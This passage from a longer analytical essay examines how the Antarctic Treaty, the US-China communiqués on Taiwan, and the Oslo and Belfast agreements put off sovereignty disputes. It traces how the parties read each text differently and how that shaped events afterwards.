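When decisions require consensus, the default outcome stands unless every party agrees to change it. The overall krill limit stayed because nobody could raise it without agreement, while the rule spreading the catch lapsed because it had an expiry date. Article IV has no expiry date, so a government that dislikes it gains nothing by refusing to agree.

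The treaty's meetings have similar trouble. In Hiroshima in May 2026, an overwhelming majority supported special protection for emperor penguins, but China and Russia opposed it, as reported in Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*. The parties also failed to agree on consultative status for Canada, Belarus and Turkey. The treaty's test of "substantial" research is vague, and the consensus rule lets one state delay an applicant for reasons unrelated to science. *Fit for Purpose* (2022), a study by the New Zealand research group NZCGS, had already recorded the complaint that states were blocking consensus for "narrow national interests".

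None of these disputes divides claimants from non-claimants. Norway, a claimant, wants more krill fishing. Argentina and Chile, which have rival claims, jointly proposed the protected area, and Brazil and Uruguay, which have no claims, support it. Under the convention a protected area cannot strengthen a claim, though a suspicious non-claimant might see the proposal as a way for two claimants to manage waters they regard as theirs.

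Part of the trouble comes from a different ambiguity, in Article II of the marine convention, which makes conservation the objective and then says that conservation "includes rational use". According to *Conservation at CCAMLR*, in which Australia and the United States explain how they read the article, a 1978 draft already had this wording, to meet some governments' concerns. A fishing state can emphasise "use", and a state that wants protected areas can point to the strict principles that follow. The conservation side has the stronger textual argument, since the convention requires all harvesting to follow those principles. But members have to apply the phrase every time they set a catch limit, whereas they can manage a fishery for decades without deciding who owns the coast.

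van Elteren (2026), in *Decisions at the end of the world*, traced 793 decisions of the treaty's meetings from 1961 to 2025. The parties still adopt many rules, and about two thirds of those adopted since 2005 amend, replace or retire an earlier one. But every binding measure since 2015 concerns a particular site, such as a protected valley or a historic hut. An annex on liability for environmental damage, which the parties adopted in 2005, is still not in force. The treaty's text and the conduct it requires on weapons and claims have lasted, while the parties have become much less able to make binding rules on anything new.

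### Why the deferral has lasted

Good drafting cannot explain why states keep obeying article IV when they could gain by breaking it, though lawyers tend to prefer that explanation. The article does remove a specific danger, since a claimant loses no legal ground by leaving its sector empty. States also keep using it. Negotiators carried it into the conventions of 1980 and 1988, and Britain relied on it against Chile in 2022.

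A simpler explanation is that Antarctica was not worth fighting over. Nobody could mine it profitably in 1959, and nobody does now, so the parties have given up little by banning mining. The krill dispute partly fits this explanation, because cooperation is weakest where there is something to sell. But as the krill catch rose from about 126,000 tonnes in 2009 to 620,000 tonnes, states argued over limits rather than closing their sectors to others. Antarctica's low value is probably a better explanation for why states have not pressed their claims than for why they built such an elaborate system around them.

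Superpower interest was important at the start. The treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union access to the whole continent, more than either could have obtained by claiming part of it, and assured each that the other would not build military bases there. The treaty has since survived the Soviet collapse, the rise of China and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that Cold War rivalry was not its main support. The incentive may have outlived the rivalry, since a large state with many stations still gains more from open access than from dividing the continent into sectors.

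Inspection supports the other explanations more than it competes with them. Van Elteren draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that people sharing a resource follow common rules if they trust others to do the same, and that watching one another gives them reason to keep trusting. But the villagers Ostrom studied could see one another every day, while Antarctic inspections are occasional. No inspection is publicly known to have found a hidden military base, which could mean that inspections deter countries from building one or that nobody wanted one. Inspectors can also recognise a missile more easily than they can tell whether a satellite dish has a scientific or military use.

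The claims have probably stayed set aside because of both the treaty's drafting and the territory's low economic value. Under Article IV, a claimant lost no legal rights by waiting, and the ice meant that it gave up little money. Inspections let governments check that their rivals were waiting too. If mining became profitable, the treaty's terms would come under pressure they have not yet faced.

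## Taiwan: one set of texts, several readings

Since 1972, the United States and China have managed their disagreement about Taiwan through three joint communiqués. These are short political statements that American officials usually treat as non-binding, so they are closer in form to the AI declarations than the Antarctic Treaty is. Neither government gave up its position on Taiwan in them. More is at stake than in Antarctica, which has no permanent population and little that anyone can sell. Taiwan has 23 million people and makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and China has never ruled out taking it by force.

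Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945, when the Republic of China (ROC), then run by the Kuomintang party (KMT), took control. The dispute began with the civil war between the KMT and the Communists. In 1949 the Communists founded the People's Republic of China (PRC) on the mainland, and the ROC government fled to Taiwan. For decades each government claimed to be the only legal government of all China, including Taiwan. The United States recognised the ROC until the end of 1978, but did not accept that Taiwan belonged to either. *China/Taiwan* (Kan, 2013), a history written for the US Congress, quotes the State Department's view around 1970 that sovereignty was "an unsettled question", because Japan had given up the island without ceding it to anyone.

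### What each side declared in Shanghai

President Richard Nixon ended his visit to China with the *Shanghai Communiqué of 28 February 1972* (1972). Much of it sets out the two governments' views in separate paragraphs. On Taiwan, the Chinese side stated that the PRC was the sole legal government of China, that Taiwan was one of its provinces and that no other country had the right to interfere. It also opposed the claim that Taiwan's status "remains to be determined", which the State Department had recently made.

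The American side declared that it "acknowledges" that "all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait" maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. A government can acknowledge a view without sharing it. As PBS points out, the wording also avoided the question of who should govern this one China.

According to Kan, an early version had "all people" instead of "all Chinese", and the State Department objected because some people on Taiwan considered themselves Taiwanese and did not agree that the island was part of China. The new phrase arguably left those people out. They had little chance to object because Taiwan was then under martial law.

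The Americans added that they did "not challenge" the Chinese position. This goes further than "takes note of that position", the wording of another version in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-13, Documents on China, 1969-1972*, because a government that does not challenge a claim will find it awkward to call the matter unsettled later.

Nixon conceded more in private. On 22 February he told Premier Zhou Enlai, "There is one China, and Taiwan is a part of China", and promised no more American statements that the island's status was undetermined, "if I can control our bureaucracy". The transcript became public in 2003. In 2007 a White House official told reporters that the ROC was "an issue undecided". Nixon's private reading evidently did not bind his successors, though Beijing had some reason to feel misled.

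### One English verb and two Chinese ones

On 1 January 1979 the United States switched recognition from the ROC to the PRC, and a second communiqué set out the terms. Its American sentence on Taiwan had changed little from the first communiqué in English, but more in Chinese.

| | 1972 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| English verb | "acknowledges" | "acknowledges" |
| Chinese verb | *renshi dao*, to realise or be aware of | *chengren*, to recognise or admit |
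| Whose view it is, in English | "all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait" | "the Chinese position" |

In the English text of 1979, the United States "recognizes" the PRC as China's only legal government and "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan. The Chinese text uses *chengren* for both verbs, so a Chinese reader could naturally conclude that Washington had accepted both.

In the memo *A translation problem in the Joint Communique* (1979), Oksenberg, a White House adviser on China, explained how this had happened. Officials in Washington had worked entirely from the English text and had not seen the Chinese version before the announcement. An American diplomat in Beijing noticed the new verb on 15 December 1978, the day of the announcement. The mission did not alert Washington, partly because Chinese officials had assured it that the change made no difference in substance,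 and several dictionaries supported this.

Oksenberg expected critics to find *chengren* stronger, so he drafted three replies. The first was that both governments had worked from the English text, which used the same language as in 1972. The second was that the United States had "signed no documents" and its view was the one expressed in English. The third was that Britain also had a communiqué containing *chengren* and had translated the word as "acknowledge".

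The British example is useful, but the other replies are weaker. The English text did change, because "the Chinese position" replaced the reference to people on both sides of the strait. If Washington is not bound by the Chinese text because it was never signed, Beijing is not bound by the English text either. When a senator raised the difference that February, Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, answered that the United States regarded the English text as "binding". He presumably meant that Washington would stand by that version, since he could not make it binding on China.

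The two governments drew opposite conclusions from the deal. The Chinese government announced that the question of Taiwan had "now been resolved between the two countries", while the American government said it expected the Chinese themselves to settle the issue peacefully, which implied that it was still open. Senator John Glenn complained in 1982 that the new wording made the United States look less like a neutral bystander and more like it accepted China's claim. He added that the State Department had insisted at each step that nothing had really changed.

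Beijing uses the term "one-China principle", under which Taiwan belongs to the PRC, while Washington uses "one-China policy". Brookings' *One China policy primer* (2017) describes the American policy as distilled from the communiqués, American statements and the Taiwan Relations Act, a US law of April 1979. The act provides for arms sales to Taiwan and treats any attempt to decide its future by force as of "grave concern". American officials therefore read the communiqués together with a law that China did not help write.

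### The arms sales communiqué and Reagan's memorandum

The two governments had not agreed on arms sales in 1979, and by 1982 China was threatening to downgrade relations unless the sales stopped. The American Institute in Taiwan's *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique (1982)* (1982) reproduces the third communiqué, which they issued on 17 August. In it, China described peaceful reunification as its "fundamental policy". The United States, "having in mind the foregoing statements of both sides", said that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales. Its sales would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity, and it intended to reduce them gradually, leading "over a period of time, to a final resolution".

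This implies no rate or end date. If sales began at $800 million a year and fell by $20 million each year (invented figures), the United States could continue them for 40 years and say throughout that it was keeping its word. "Final resolution" is just as open to interpretation, and China could take it to mean an end to the sales. In a cable of 10 July, which the American Institute in Taiwan has published, the United States insisted that it was not affirming an end to sales even as an ultimate objective.

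The larger disagreement was over whether the promise was conditional. On the day of the communiqué, President Ronald Reagan sent a secret memorandum to his secretaries of state and defence. He wrote that America's willingness to reduce sales was "conditioned absolutely" on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution, and that Taiwan's defence capability relative to China's "will be maintained".

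The communiqué gives the first point some support, since the American promises follow China's statement of policy. But "having in mind" is weaker than "on condition that", and China could say it had described its policy on an internal matter without promising Washington anything. The second point is harder to find in the text. Suppose China has 400 fighter aircraft and Taiwan 100, and China then doubles its fleet without threatening anyone. To keep the balance, as the memorandum requires, the United States would have to help Taiwan obtain another 100. That is perhaps far more than it had sold in recent years, and the communiqué rules it out.

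Reagan made part of his reading public. He said that day that sales would continue "with the full expectation" that China's approach would remain peaceful, and an assistant secretary of state told Congress the next day that the document "must be read as a whole". Beijing therefore knew that Washington saw a link between the two, but not how strict it was, and neither statement mentioned a promise to maintain the military balance. A journalist disclosed the memorandum in 1999. The first Trump administration declassified it in 2019 and released two related cables in 2020. The Congressional Research Service (2020) saw the declassification as a way to emphasise the link, and the Taipei Times (2020) read the release of the cables as an attempt to strengthen deterrence.

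The memorandum's date shows that later presidents didn't invent the condition to justify selling more weapons. The memorandum shows what Reagan meant, but not what the two governments agreed. Even for a treaty, the Vienna Convention counts a document that one side writes when the treaty is concluded as context only if the other side accepts it as related to the treaty. China hadn't seen the memorandum, so it couldn't have accepted it.

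The U.S. Departments of State and Justice also told the Senate in 1982 that the communiqué contained "parallel and interrelated statements of policy" and imposed no obligations under international law. China nevertheless accuses the United States of violating it. China's best example may be from September 1992, when President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters, far more advanced than the F-5Es and F-104Gs that Washington was supplying in 1982. Bush said that he was keeping to the communiqués, but he treated the 1982 text's numerical limit as a general aim, saying that the text's importance lay in promoting peace and stability through "mutual restraint".

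### Six assurances that were mostly about the past

In July 1982, while the talks were still going on, the American representative in Taipei delivered six assurances to Taiwan's president on a sheet with no letterhead or signature. The United States:

- had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales to Taiwan;
- had not agreed to consult Beijing about those sales;
- would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing;
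- had not agreed to revise the Taiwan Relations Act;
- had not altered its position on sovereignty over Taiwan;
- would not press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing.

Of the six assurances, only the refusals to mediate and to press Taiwan are promises about the future. The other four describe what Washington had or hadn't done by 1982. The Straits Times' *China's Xi presses Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in stark call* says the assurances state that the United States "would not" consult China on arms sales, which is how Taipei would like to read them. But a president who raised the subject with Beijing today could point out that the assurance only denied an agreement to consult.

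The assurance on sovereignty exists in several versions. In the cable of 10 July, Washington told Taiwan that it had "not agreed to take any position", while the wording in the August cable was "has not altered its position". Taiwan's vice foreign minister, who translated the assurances into Chinese, later gave a much stronger version in his memoirs, in which the United States "cannot support" Beijing's position. The 1979 translation was also firmer than the original, but this one favoured Taiwan.

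### What Taipei and Beijing exchanged in 1992

Taipei and Beijing did not recognise each other, so they dealt through two semi-official bodies, Taiwan's Straits Exchange Foundation and China's Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits. They met in Hong Kong from 28 to 30 October 1992 to discuss practical matters such as certifying documents, and got stuck on how to refer to "one China". Taiwan's side proposed that each side express its own position orally. On 3 November the Chinese side said it "fully respects and accepts" the proposal.

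The Chinese association then wrote in a letter on 16 November that both sides supported the one-China principle and sought unification, but that talks on routine matters would not involve the political meaning of "one China". Taipei had published its own definition that August, in which the one China was the ROC. The two sides had agreed on a procedure and put off the question of what "one China" meant, which was enough for their senior representatives to meet in Singapore in 1993.

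Su Chi, a KMT official, coined the name "1992 Consensus" for this understanding in April 2000, after Chen Shui-bian of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) had won the presidency and before he took office. The DPP had long favoured independence and rejected the idea of "one China". A name without those words might have let Chen accept the understanding without endorsing the idea, but the DPP turned it down.

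The KMT's full formula is "one China, respective interpretations", which lets a Taiwanese president say that the one China is the ROC. Beijing has seldom confirmed the "respective interpretations" part. In March 2008 China's leader, Hu Jintao, discussed the consensus by telephone with President George W. Bush. Xinhua's English report said that the two sides recognised one China but agreed to differ on its definition. Its Chinese report mentioned the "1992 Consensus" without that explanation. When Taiwan's KMT president, Ma Ying-jeou, said in December 2010 that the Communists had recognised the consensus, Beijing agreed that the consensus existed but again did not mention interpretations.

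This was still enough for eight years of talks and more than twenty agreements. Ma could tell voters that Beijing tolerated the ROC, and Beijing could tell its own public that Taiwan had accepted one China.

In January 2019 Xi Jinping described the consensus as an understanding that both sides belong to one China and will work together towards national reunification. In the same speech he proposed "one country, two systems", the arrangement for Hong Kong, as the basis for Taiwan's future. Both parts of his definition were already in the 1992 letter, so he could claim that he had changed nothing. But he omitted the agreement that had made the consensus possible, which was to keep the political meaning of "one China" out of the talks. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's DPP president, replied that Taiwan had never accepted the consensus. Xi's narrower definition probably hurt the KMT more than the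 DPP, because the KMT's policy depended on Beijing tolerating different interpretations of "one China", and only Beijing could confirm that it did.

The DPP acknowledges that the talks took place. Chen suggested in 2004 that the "1992 meeting" could be the basis for new talks, and in 2016 Tsai accepted the meeting as a historical fact. Beijing wanted the word "consensus" and cut off official contact with her government. The DPP has the better historical case about the word, since the letters record no common view of what "one China" means, but the KMT is right that the two sides settled something. Raymond Burghardt, then the American representative in Taipei, said in 2001 that he was "not sure why you could call that a consensus" and that he called it "an agreement".

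### "Does not support" and "opposes" in 2026

American presidents have usually said that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. China wants them to say that the United States opposes it. If Taiwan planned a referendum on changing the country's official name, a government that didn't support independence could stay out of the argument, while one that opposed it would have trouble explaining why it hadn't tried to stop the vote. Jennifer Welch, a former White House official, similarly says in Business Standard's *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* that opposing implies "an active effort" to contain pro-independence forces.

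The distinction between "oppose" and "do not support" has been less firm than officials suggest. In a secret letter of August 1995, President Bill Clinton reportedly told China's leader that the United States would "oppose" Taiwan independence, though his administration later said in public only that it did not support it. In February 2025 the State Department removed even the weaker statement, "we do not support Taiwan independence," from its fact sheet on the island.

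Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In May, Xi warned in Beijing that the two countries could clash over Taiwan, while Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called American policy "unchanged", according to AP's *Rubio Says US Policy Toward Taiwan is 'unchanged'*. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged the United States to "adhere to the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence". The word "adhere" implies that the United States already opposed independence.

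The two governments' accounts of that visit differed even more over Taiwan than over AI. China's readout covered Taiwan, but the American one did not (Focus Taiwan, *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks*, 2026). The next day, the American ambassador in Beijing said that U.S. policy on Taiwan had not changed (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks*, 2026), and Taiwan's deputy foreign minister soon agreed.

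After the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xinhua reported that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwan independence, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence*. This is only the Chinese account, but Chinese state media would hardly have reported "does not support" if Trump had said "opposes". The official US wording therefore seems not to have changed during the year.

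American conduct changed more. By September Trump had spent months delaying a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, which he called "a very good negotiating chip". Reagan's memorandum ties arms sales to the threat from China. A president who trades them for something else is using a different test, even if every official says the policy hasn't changed.

### What has lasted

The texts of the communiqués have lasted best. No government has amended or renounced them, and American presidents of both parties have reaffirmed them. This is easy to do because each side reaffirms its own reading of them.

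Some of the conduct has lasted. The United States withdrew its forces, closed its embassy in Taipei, and has kept its relations with Taiwan formally unofficial. China has not invaded, and Taiwan has not declared independence. But the United States never stopped selling arms to Taiwan, and its cabinet members have visited the island since 1992. China began building up its missile forces opposite Taiwan in the early 1990s, and in 2005 it passed a law authorising "non-peaceful means" under certain conditions. Each government can cite the other's actions to justify its own.

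The parties never agreed on who owns Taiwan, but for a time they shared an understanding of how to live with the disagreement. That understanding has weakened. It depended on the governments on both sides of the strait believing in one China, which the Americans recorded in 1972 in a sentence about "all Chinese". That sentence no longer describes Taiwan, which has since become a democracy. Most of its people tell pollsters that they are Taiwanese rather than Chinese, and the DPP has held the presidency since 2016.

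### Whether ambiguity or deterrence kept the peace

The communiqués are ambiguous about Taiwan's status. This is easy to confuse with "strategic ambiguity", the usual term for the ambiguity in American policy about whether the United States would fight to defend the island. Congress discussed this second ambiguity when it wrote "grave concern" into the Taiwan Relations Act. Representative Christopher Dodd found the phrase strong and unambiguous, while Representative Dan Quayle called it "a very ambiguous term we read every day in the newspapers".

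Those who credit ambiguity about Taiwan's status argue that it made waiting tolerable, because leaders who believe unification is still possible have less reason to risk a war. China stopped shelling Taiwan's offshore islands on 1 January 1979, the day it established diplomatic relations with the United States. Mao Zedong had told Henry Kissinger in 1973 that China could do without Taiwan for now and "let it come after 100 years", and in 1984 Deng Xiaoping spoke of 1,000. But China and the United States also feared the Soviet Union in those years, which gave them a separate reason to get along.

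Those who credit deterrence point out that for decades China could not have crossed the strait against American opposition. The crisis of 1995–96 supports them. After Washington let Taiwan's president visit an American university, China fired missiles into the sea near the island, and Clinton sent two aircraft carriers. All three communiqués were in place and did not prevent the crisis. But the crisis began with a dispute over status, because Beijing thought the visit treated Taiwan as a country.

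As China's forces grow, an unclear American commitment may become more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful invasion is worth 100 to Beijing and a failed one costs it 300. There is a 50% chance that the United States intervenes, and if it does, the invasion fails 90% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds. The chance of failure is 45%, so Beijing expects

0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 300 = −80

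and does not attack. If a stronger Chinese military cuts the failure rate against American intervention to 40%, the overall chance of failure falls to 20%, and Beijing expects

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

An American president could respond with a clear promise to fight. If this raised the chance of intervention to 90%, Beijing's chance of failure would be 36% and its expected payoff would be −44.

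That calculation seems to favour clarity, but it assumes that Beijing loses nothing by waiting. If the same president also recognised Taiwan as a country, Chinese leaders might decide that waiting meant losing it for good. If they put that loss at 50, an attack worth −44 would look better than waiting. Deterrence has probably done more to prevent an invasion than the communiqués have, but it works best while Beijing can still believe that Taiwan's status is open. The United States could therefore be clearer about whether it would fight while staying vague about who owns the island, provided that Beijing believed the two questions could be kept separate.

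## Oslo and Belfast: postponed questions without and with a way to decide them

The communiqués on Taiwan set neither a date nor a method for settling who owns the island. Two peace agreements of the 1990s each set one but not the other. In the Oslo Accords, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) gave themselves until May 1999 to settle the future of the West Bank and the Gaza Strip, but did not agree on how to decide it if their talks failed. In the Good Friday or Belfast Agreement of 1998, Britain, Ireland and most of Northern Ireland's parties accepted that a majority vote would decide whether Northern Ireland stayed in the United Kingdom, but set no date for a vote.

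An uprising in which about 4,000 people died began seven years after the first Oslo accord, while the Irish Republican Army (IRA) took the same time after the Belfast Agreement to finish giving up its weapons.

### What Oslo postponed, and until when

The two sides signed the first accord, the Declaration of Principles, in Washington on 13 September 1993. The American and Russian ambassadors, Albright and Vorontsov (1993), circulated it at the United Nations with their *Letter dated 8 October 1993 from the Permanent Representatives*. Israel was to withdraw from Gaza and the Jericho area and hand some powers to an elected Palestinian council for up to five years. Meanwhile the two sides would negotiate a permanent settlement based on Resolution 242, whose withdrawal clause they had never read the same way. They left these subjects to the permanent-status talks, along with "other issues of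 common interest":

- Jerusalem;
- refugees;
- Israeli settlements;
- security arrangements;
- borders;
- relations and cooperation with other neighbours.

Palestinian statehood is not on Oslo's list of postponed questions. PA-X, a database of peace agreements, records no specific mention of independence, self-determination or a referendum in its entry for the *Declaration of Principles on Interim Self-Government Arrangements*. An Israeli minister could therefore tell voters that he had promised no state, while a PLO official could describe one as the obvious outcome of the process.

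The second accord, Oslo II, followed on 28 September 1995, and Albright and Lavrov (1995) circulated it with their *Letter dated 27 December 1995 from the Permanent Representatives*. Oslo II counted the five years from 4 May 1994, so they ended in May 1999. Neither accord specified what would happen if the talks had failed by then. A joint committee would handle disputes, but it could decide only by agreement. Conciliation and arbitration also needed the consent of both sides, so either side could block every route to a decision.

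Until the two sides agreed otherwise, Israel kept all the powers it had not transferred. A missed deadline would therefore be worse for the Palestinians than for Israel.

### Claims, conduct and the word "status"

Under the first Oslo accord, "agreements reached for the interim period" should not prejudice the outcome of the permanent-status talks. If the two sides agreed that Israeli soldiers would guard a road for five years, Israel could not later cite that agreement as proof that the road was Israeli. But the clause would not apply if Israel built a town beside the road, because building a town is not an agreement.

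Oslo II preserved each side's "existing rights, claims or positions" and also prohibited "any step that will change the status" of the West Bank and Gaza before the talks ended. Palestinians read this as a ban on building settlements. POICA (2001), a Palestinian project that monitors settlements, quoted the clause against Israel after listing land that settlers had taken over during the peace talks. Israel has argued that "status" means legal status, so the clause rules out annexation or a declaration of statehood but not new houses. According to MERIP (1996), a research group on the Middle East, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed that Oslo's wording was loose enough to permit his building plans.

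Israel has a reasonable argument from the text, which leaves settlements for later talks, excludes them from the Palestinian council's authority and does not mention a freeze. The Palestinians can answer that in Oslo II both sides also promised to preserve the "integrity" of the West Bank and Gaza as a single territorial unit, which is hard to reconcile with building new Israeli towns between Palestinian ones.

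Even a clause that perfectly preserved both sides' legal claims would not have kept their bargaining positions equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Israel would give up an empty hill for concessions worth 10, and that the hill is worth 15 to the Palestinians, so the two sides can strike a bargain. Israel then settles 500 families there. Moving them out would mean spending money and losing votes, together worth another 10 to its government, so it now wants 20, which is more than the hill is worth to the Palestinians. Nobody's legal claim has changed, but the bargain is no longer possible. The Antarctic rule that nobody gains title from interim acts would not have helped, because it would not reduce the money and votes lost by moving people.

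Governments do sometimes remove settlers, as Israel did from Sinai in 1982 and from Gaza in 2005, but the West Bank had far more of them.

### What changed between 1993 and 2000

The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem published yearly settler numbers in *Land Grab* (2002), as did the Israeli campaign group Peace Now in *Israeli Settler Population Since 1967* (2017) and the Palestinian statistics bureau, PCBS, in *Number of Settlers in the Israeli Settlements in the West Bank*.

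| Source and area | 1993 | 2000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Land Grab*, West Bank without East Jerusalem | 110,900 | 191,600 | 73% |
| Peace Now, without East Jerusalem, apparently including Gaza | 116,300 | 198,300 | 71% |
| PCBS, West Bank without the part of Jerusalem that Israel annexed | 122,320 | 205,113 | 68% |
| PCBS, the annexed part of Jerusalem | 146,436 | 173,986 | 19% |

The text of *Land Grab* reports growth of about 90% in the number of settlers, but it starts from 100,500, the figure its table gives for 1992.

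Settlements grew at a slower rate after the accords, but from a larger population, so they added more people. On Peace Now's figures, the settler population rose by 12 to 15% a year from 1990 to 1992 and by 5 to 10% a year from 1993 to 2000. It grew by about 82,000 in the seven years after 1993, compared with about 63,000 in the seven years before.

Yitzhak Rabin, who became prime minister in 1992, had promised the United States that he would build no new settlements and expand existing ones only for "natural growth". His government made exceptions for the Jordan Valley and a broadly drawn Greater Jerusalem. *Land Grab* points out that nobody defined "natural growth", and that every Israeli government after 1993 counted both births and people who moved in from Israel. If the settler population had grown at the same rate as Israel's whole population, Peace Now's figure for 2000 would have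 been about 139,000 instead of 198,300. Larger families may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

Violence also continued against both sides. According to B'Tselem's *Fatalities in the first Intifada*, Israeli forces killed 306 Palestinians in the occupied territories between the signing of the first accord and 28 September 2000, and Israeli civilians killed another 61. Many of those 61 died in February 1994, when a settler shot worshippers in a Hebron mosque. By the end of 1998, Palestinians had killed 90 Israelis in the territories, about half of them civilians. Inside Israel, according to B'Tselem's *Palestinians killed in the Occupied Territories (including East Jerusalem)*, Palestinians killed 124 civilians and 42 members of the security forces over the whole period. Most of the civilians killed there died in 1994, 1996 and 1997, and only two died between the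 start of 1998 and the uprising.

Each side considered its own duties conditional and the other's absolute. In Oslo II both sides had promised to act "immediately, efficiently and effectively" against terrorism, violence and incitement. Netanyahu's government treated Palestinian success against terrorism as a condition for further withdrawals. The Palestinians pointed out that the text scheduled withdrawals in three stages over 18 months from all land except the postponed areas and some "specified military locations". In a conversation filmed in 2001, Netanyahu recalled that nobody had defined those locations and that he considered the whole Jordan Valley one. By 2000 the Palestinians had full or partial control of about 40% of the West Bank.

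### Why Oslo collapsed

Yasser Arafat, the PLO leader, had threatened to declare a state when the deadline passed on 4 May 1999, but he put it off. Ehud Barak then defeated Netanyahu, and the two sides set a new target of September 2000. President Clinton's summit at Camp David failed that July, and the uprising began at the end of September. Talks resumed at Taba in Egypt in January 2001 and stopped when Barak was about to lose an election.

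Leadership explains the growth of Israeli settlements poorly, because they grew under every prime minister. *Land Grab* records the most new building in 2000, under Barak, who also offered the Palestinians more land than any of his predecessors had. Many accounts still blame the leaders for Oslo's failure, and their choices at the Camp David summit clearly mattered. Clinton and Barak held Arafat responsible for the summit's failure, though Robert Malley, who was on the American team, later found fault with all three leaders. An Israeli extremist had also murdered Rabin in November 1995, and no later prime minister had the same authority on security.

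Violence more plausibly did lasting damage. Bombings in early 1996 helped Netanyahu win that May's election by less than one percentage point, and the permanent-status talks, which had just opened, then stalled for years. But attacks inside Israel had almost stopped by the time of Camp David, so they cannot directly explain why that summit failed.

Each side also accuses the other of never having meant to keep its word. Israelis cite a 1994 speech in which Arafat compared Oslo to a truce that the Prophet Muhammad's side later ended, and Palestinians cite the settlements. A committee led by the former US senator George Mitchell examined the Israeli claim that Palestinian leaders had planned the violence of the uprising and the Palestinian claim that Israel had used excessive force against peaceful protests. According to ECF's *Mitchell Report*, the committee found no evidence that either side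 had deliberately escalated the violence. Bad faith is hard to prove when a text can be read two ways, because a party that sincerely follows its own reading looks like a cheat to the other.

Asymmetry of power explains the most about the interim period. Israel controlled the land and the borders, and could build settlements while it negotiated. The PLO had already made one of its main concessions by recognising Israel in 1993, before the talks on a permanent agreement. But weaker parties sometimes accept deals, so asymmetry cannot fully explain the collapse.

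JTA's *Despite attacks and pressure settlements continue to grow* reports that the Palestinians gave settlement building as one reason they lost trust in Barak. Many Israelis answered that he had been willing to dismantle almost all the settlements for peace, so the settlements could not have been an obstacle. Both sides can find support in the final offers, because a border was still possible but the settlements had largely determined where it would run. In December 2000 Clinton proposed a Palestinian state on 94 to 96% of the West Bank, with some 80% of the settlers living in blocs that Israel would keep.

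### How Northern Ireland can change its status

When most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in the early 1920s, six northern counties stayed. Unionists, who are mostly Protestant, want Northern Ireland to remain British, while nationalists, who are mostly Catholic, want a united Ireland. About 3,500 people died in the conflict between the late 1960s and 1998, and the IRA, which fought for a united Ireland, killed about half of them.

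*The Northern Ireland Peace Agreement* (1998) reproduces the text that the parties reached on 10 April 1998. Under its consent principle, Northern Ireland remains part of the United Kingdom unless a majority of those voting there choose a united Ireland. The rules for a vote are:

- The secretary of state for Northern Ireland, a British minister, may call a poll.
- The minister must call one if a majority for a united Ireland "appears likely".
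- At least seven years must pass between polls.
- If a majority chooses a united Ireland and the Republic also consents, both governments have a "binding obligation" to introduce and support the necessary laws.

The agreement also gives each side less to fear from losing. Whichever state governs Northern Ireland must treat both communities with "rigorous impartiality", and people there can keep both British and Irish citizenship if its status changes.

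The word "likely" is vague, and the agreement does not specify what evidence the secretary of state should use. One secretary of state might rely on opinion polls and another on election results. Raymond McCord, whose son was murdered by loyalist paramilitaries, asked the courts to make the government publish a policy on when it would call a vote. Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal refused in 2020. No secretary of state has yet called a vote under the agreement.

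PA-X's *The Agreement Reached in the Multi-Party Negotiations* (1998) records that the parties did not sign the multi-party text. The two governments signed a separate treaty and attached that text to it, as The Irish Times' *Full Text Of The Agreement (13)* shows. The governments' promise on consent was therefore much firmer in law than the parties' promise on disarmament.

### What the parties promised about weapons

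In the version held by CAIN, Ulster University's archive on the conflict, the multi-party text carefully hedges its promise on disarmament, or "decommissioning". The parties would work in good faith with an independent commission and "use any influence they may have" to disarm all paramilitary groups within two years of the referendums on the agreement and "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement".

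| Phrase | Unionist reading | Republican reading |
|---|---|---|
| "any influence they may have" | Sinn Féin is the IRA's political wing and can deliver its weapons | Sinn Féin is a separate party and can only try to persuade the IRA |
| "within two years" | Disarmament must start at once to finish on time | Two years is a target for the end, with no date for the start |
| "in the context of" the settlement | Sinn Féin should not enter government before the IRA starts | Disarmament should come alongside police reform and British troop withdrawals |

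On the last day of the talks, the Ulster Unionist Party, then the largest unionist party, almost rejected the agreement because of this wording. Its leader, David Trimble, told Clinton by telephone that there was "absolutely no expectation" that anyone would honour the promise. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1998), he feared having to govern alongside a fully armed organisation. Under the agreement, the assembly could remove ministers who did not keep to peaceful means, but only with support from both communities, and Trimble did not expect the main moderate nationalist party to give it.

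Tony Blair, the British prime minister, refused to reopen the text. His adviser Holmes (1998) recalled in *4 Extracts from final report* that "we concocted a letter to Trimble" and sent it "without much hope". In *Letter from Tony Blair to David Trimble*, Blair (1998) promised that if the rules on removing ministers proved ineffective in the first six months, he would support changing them. He also wrote that "in our view" disarmament should begin straight away. Soon after the letter and Clinton's call, Trimble narrowly won a vote among his colleagues, and the parties approved the agreement that evening.

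Blair's letter gave Trimble something to show his party, but like Reagan's memorandum on Taiwan, it recorded only one side's reading, and Sinn Féin had not agreed to it. Blair also promised only to "support" changes, and he did not define when the rules would count as ineffective.

### Five years late

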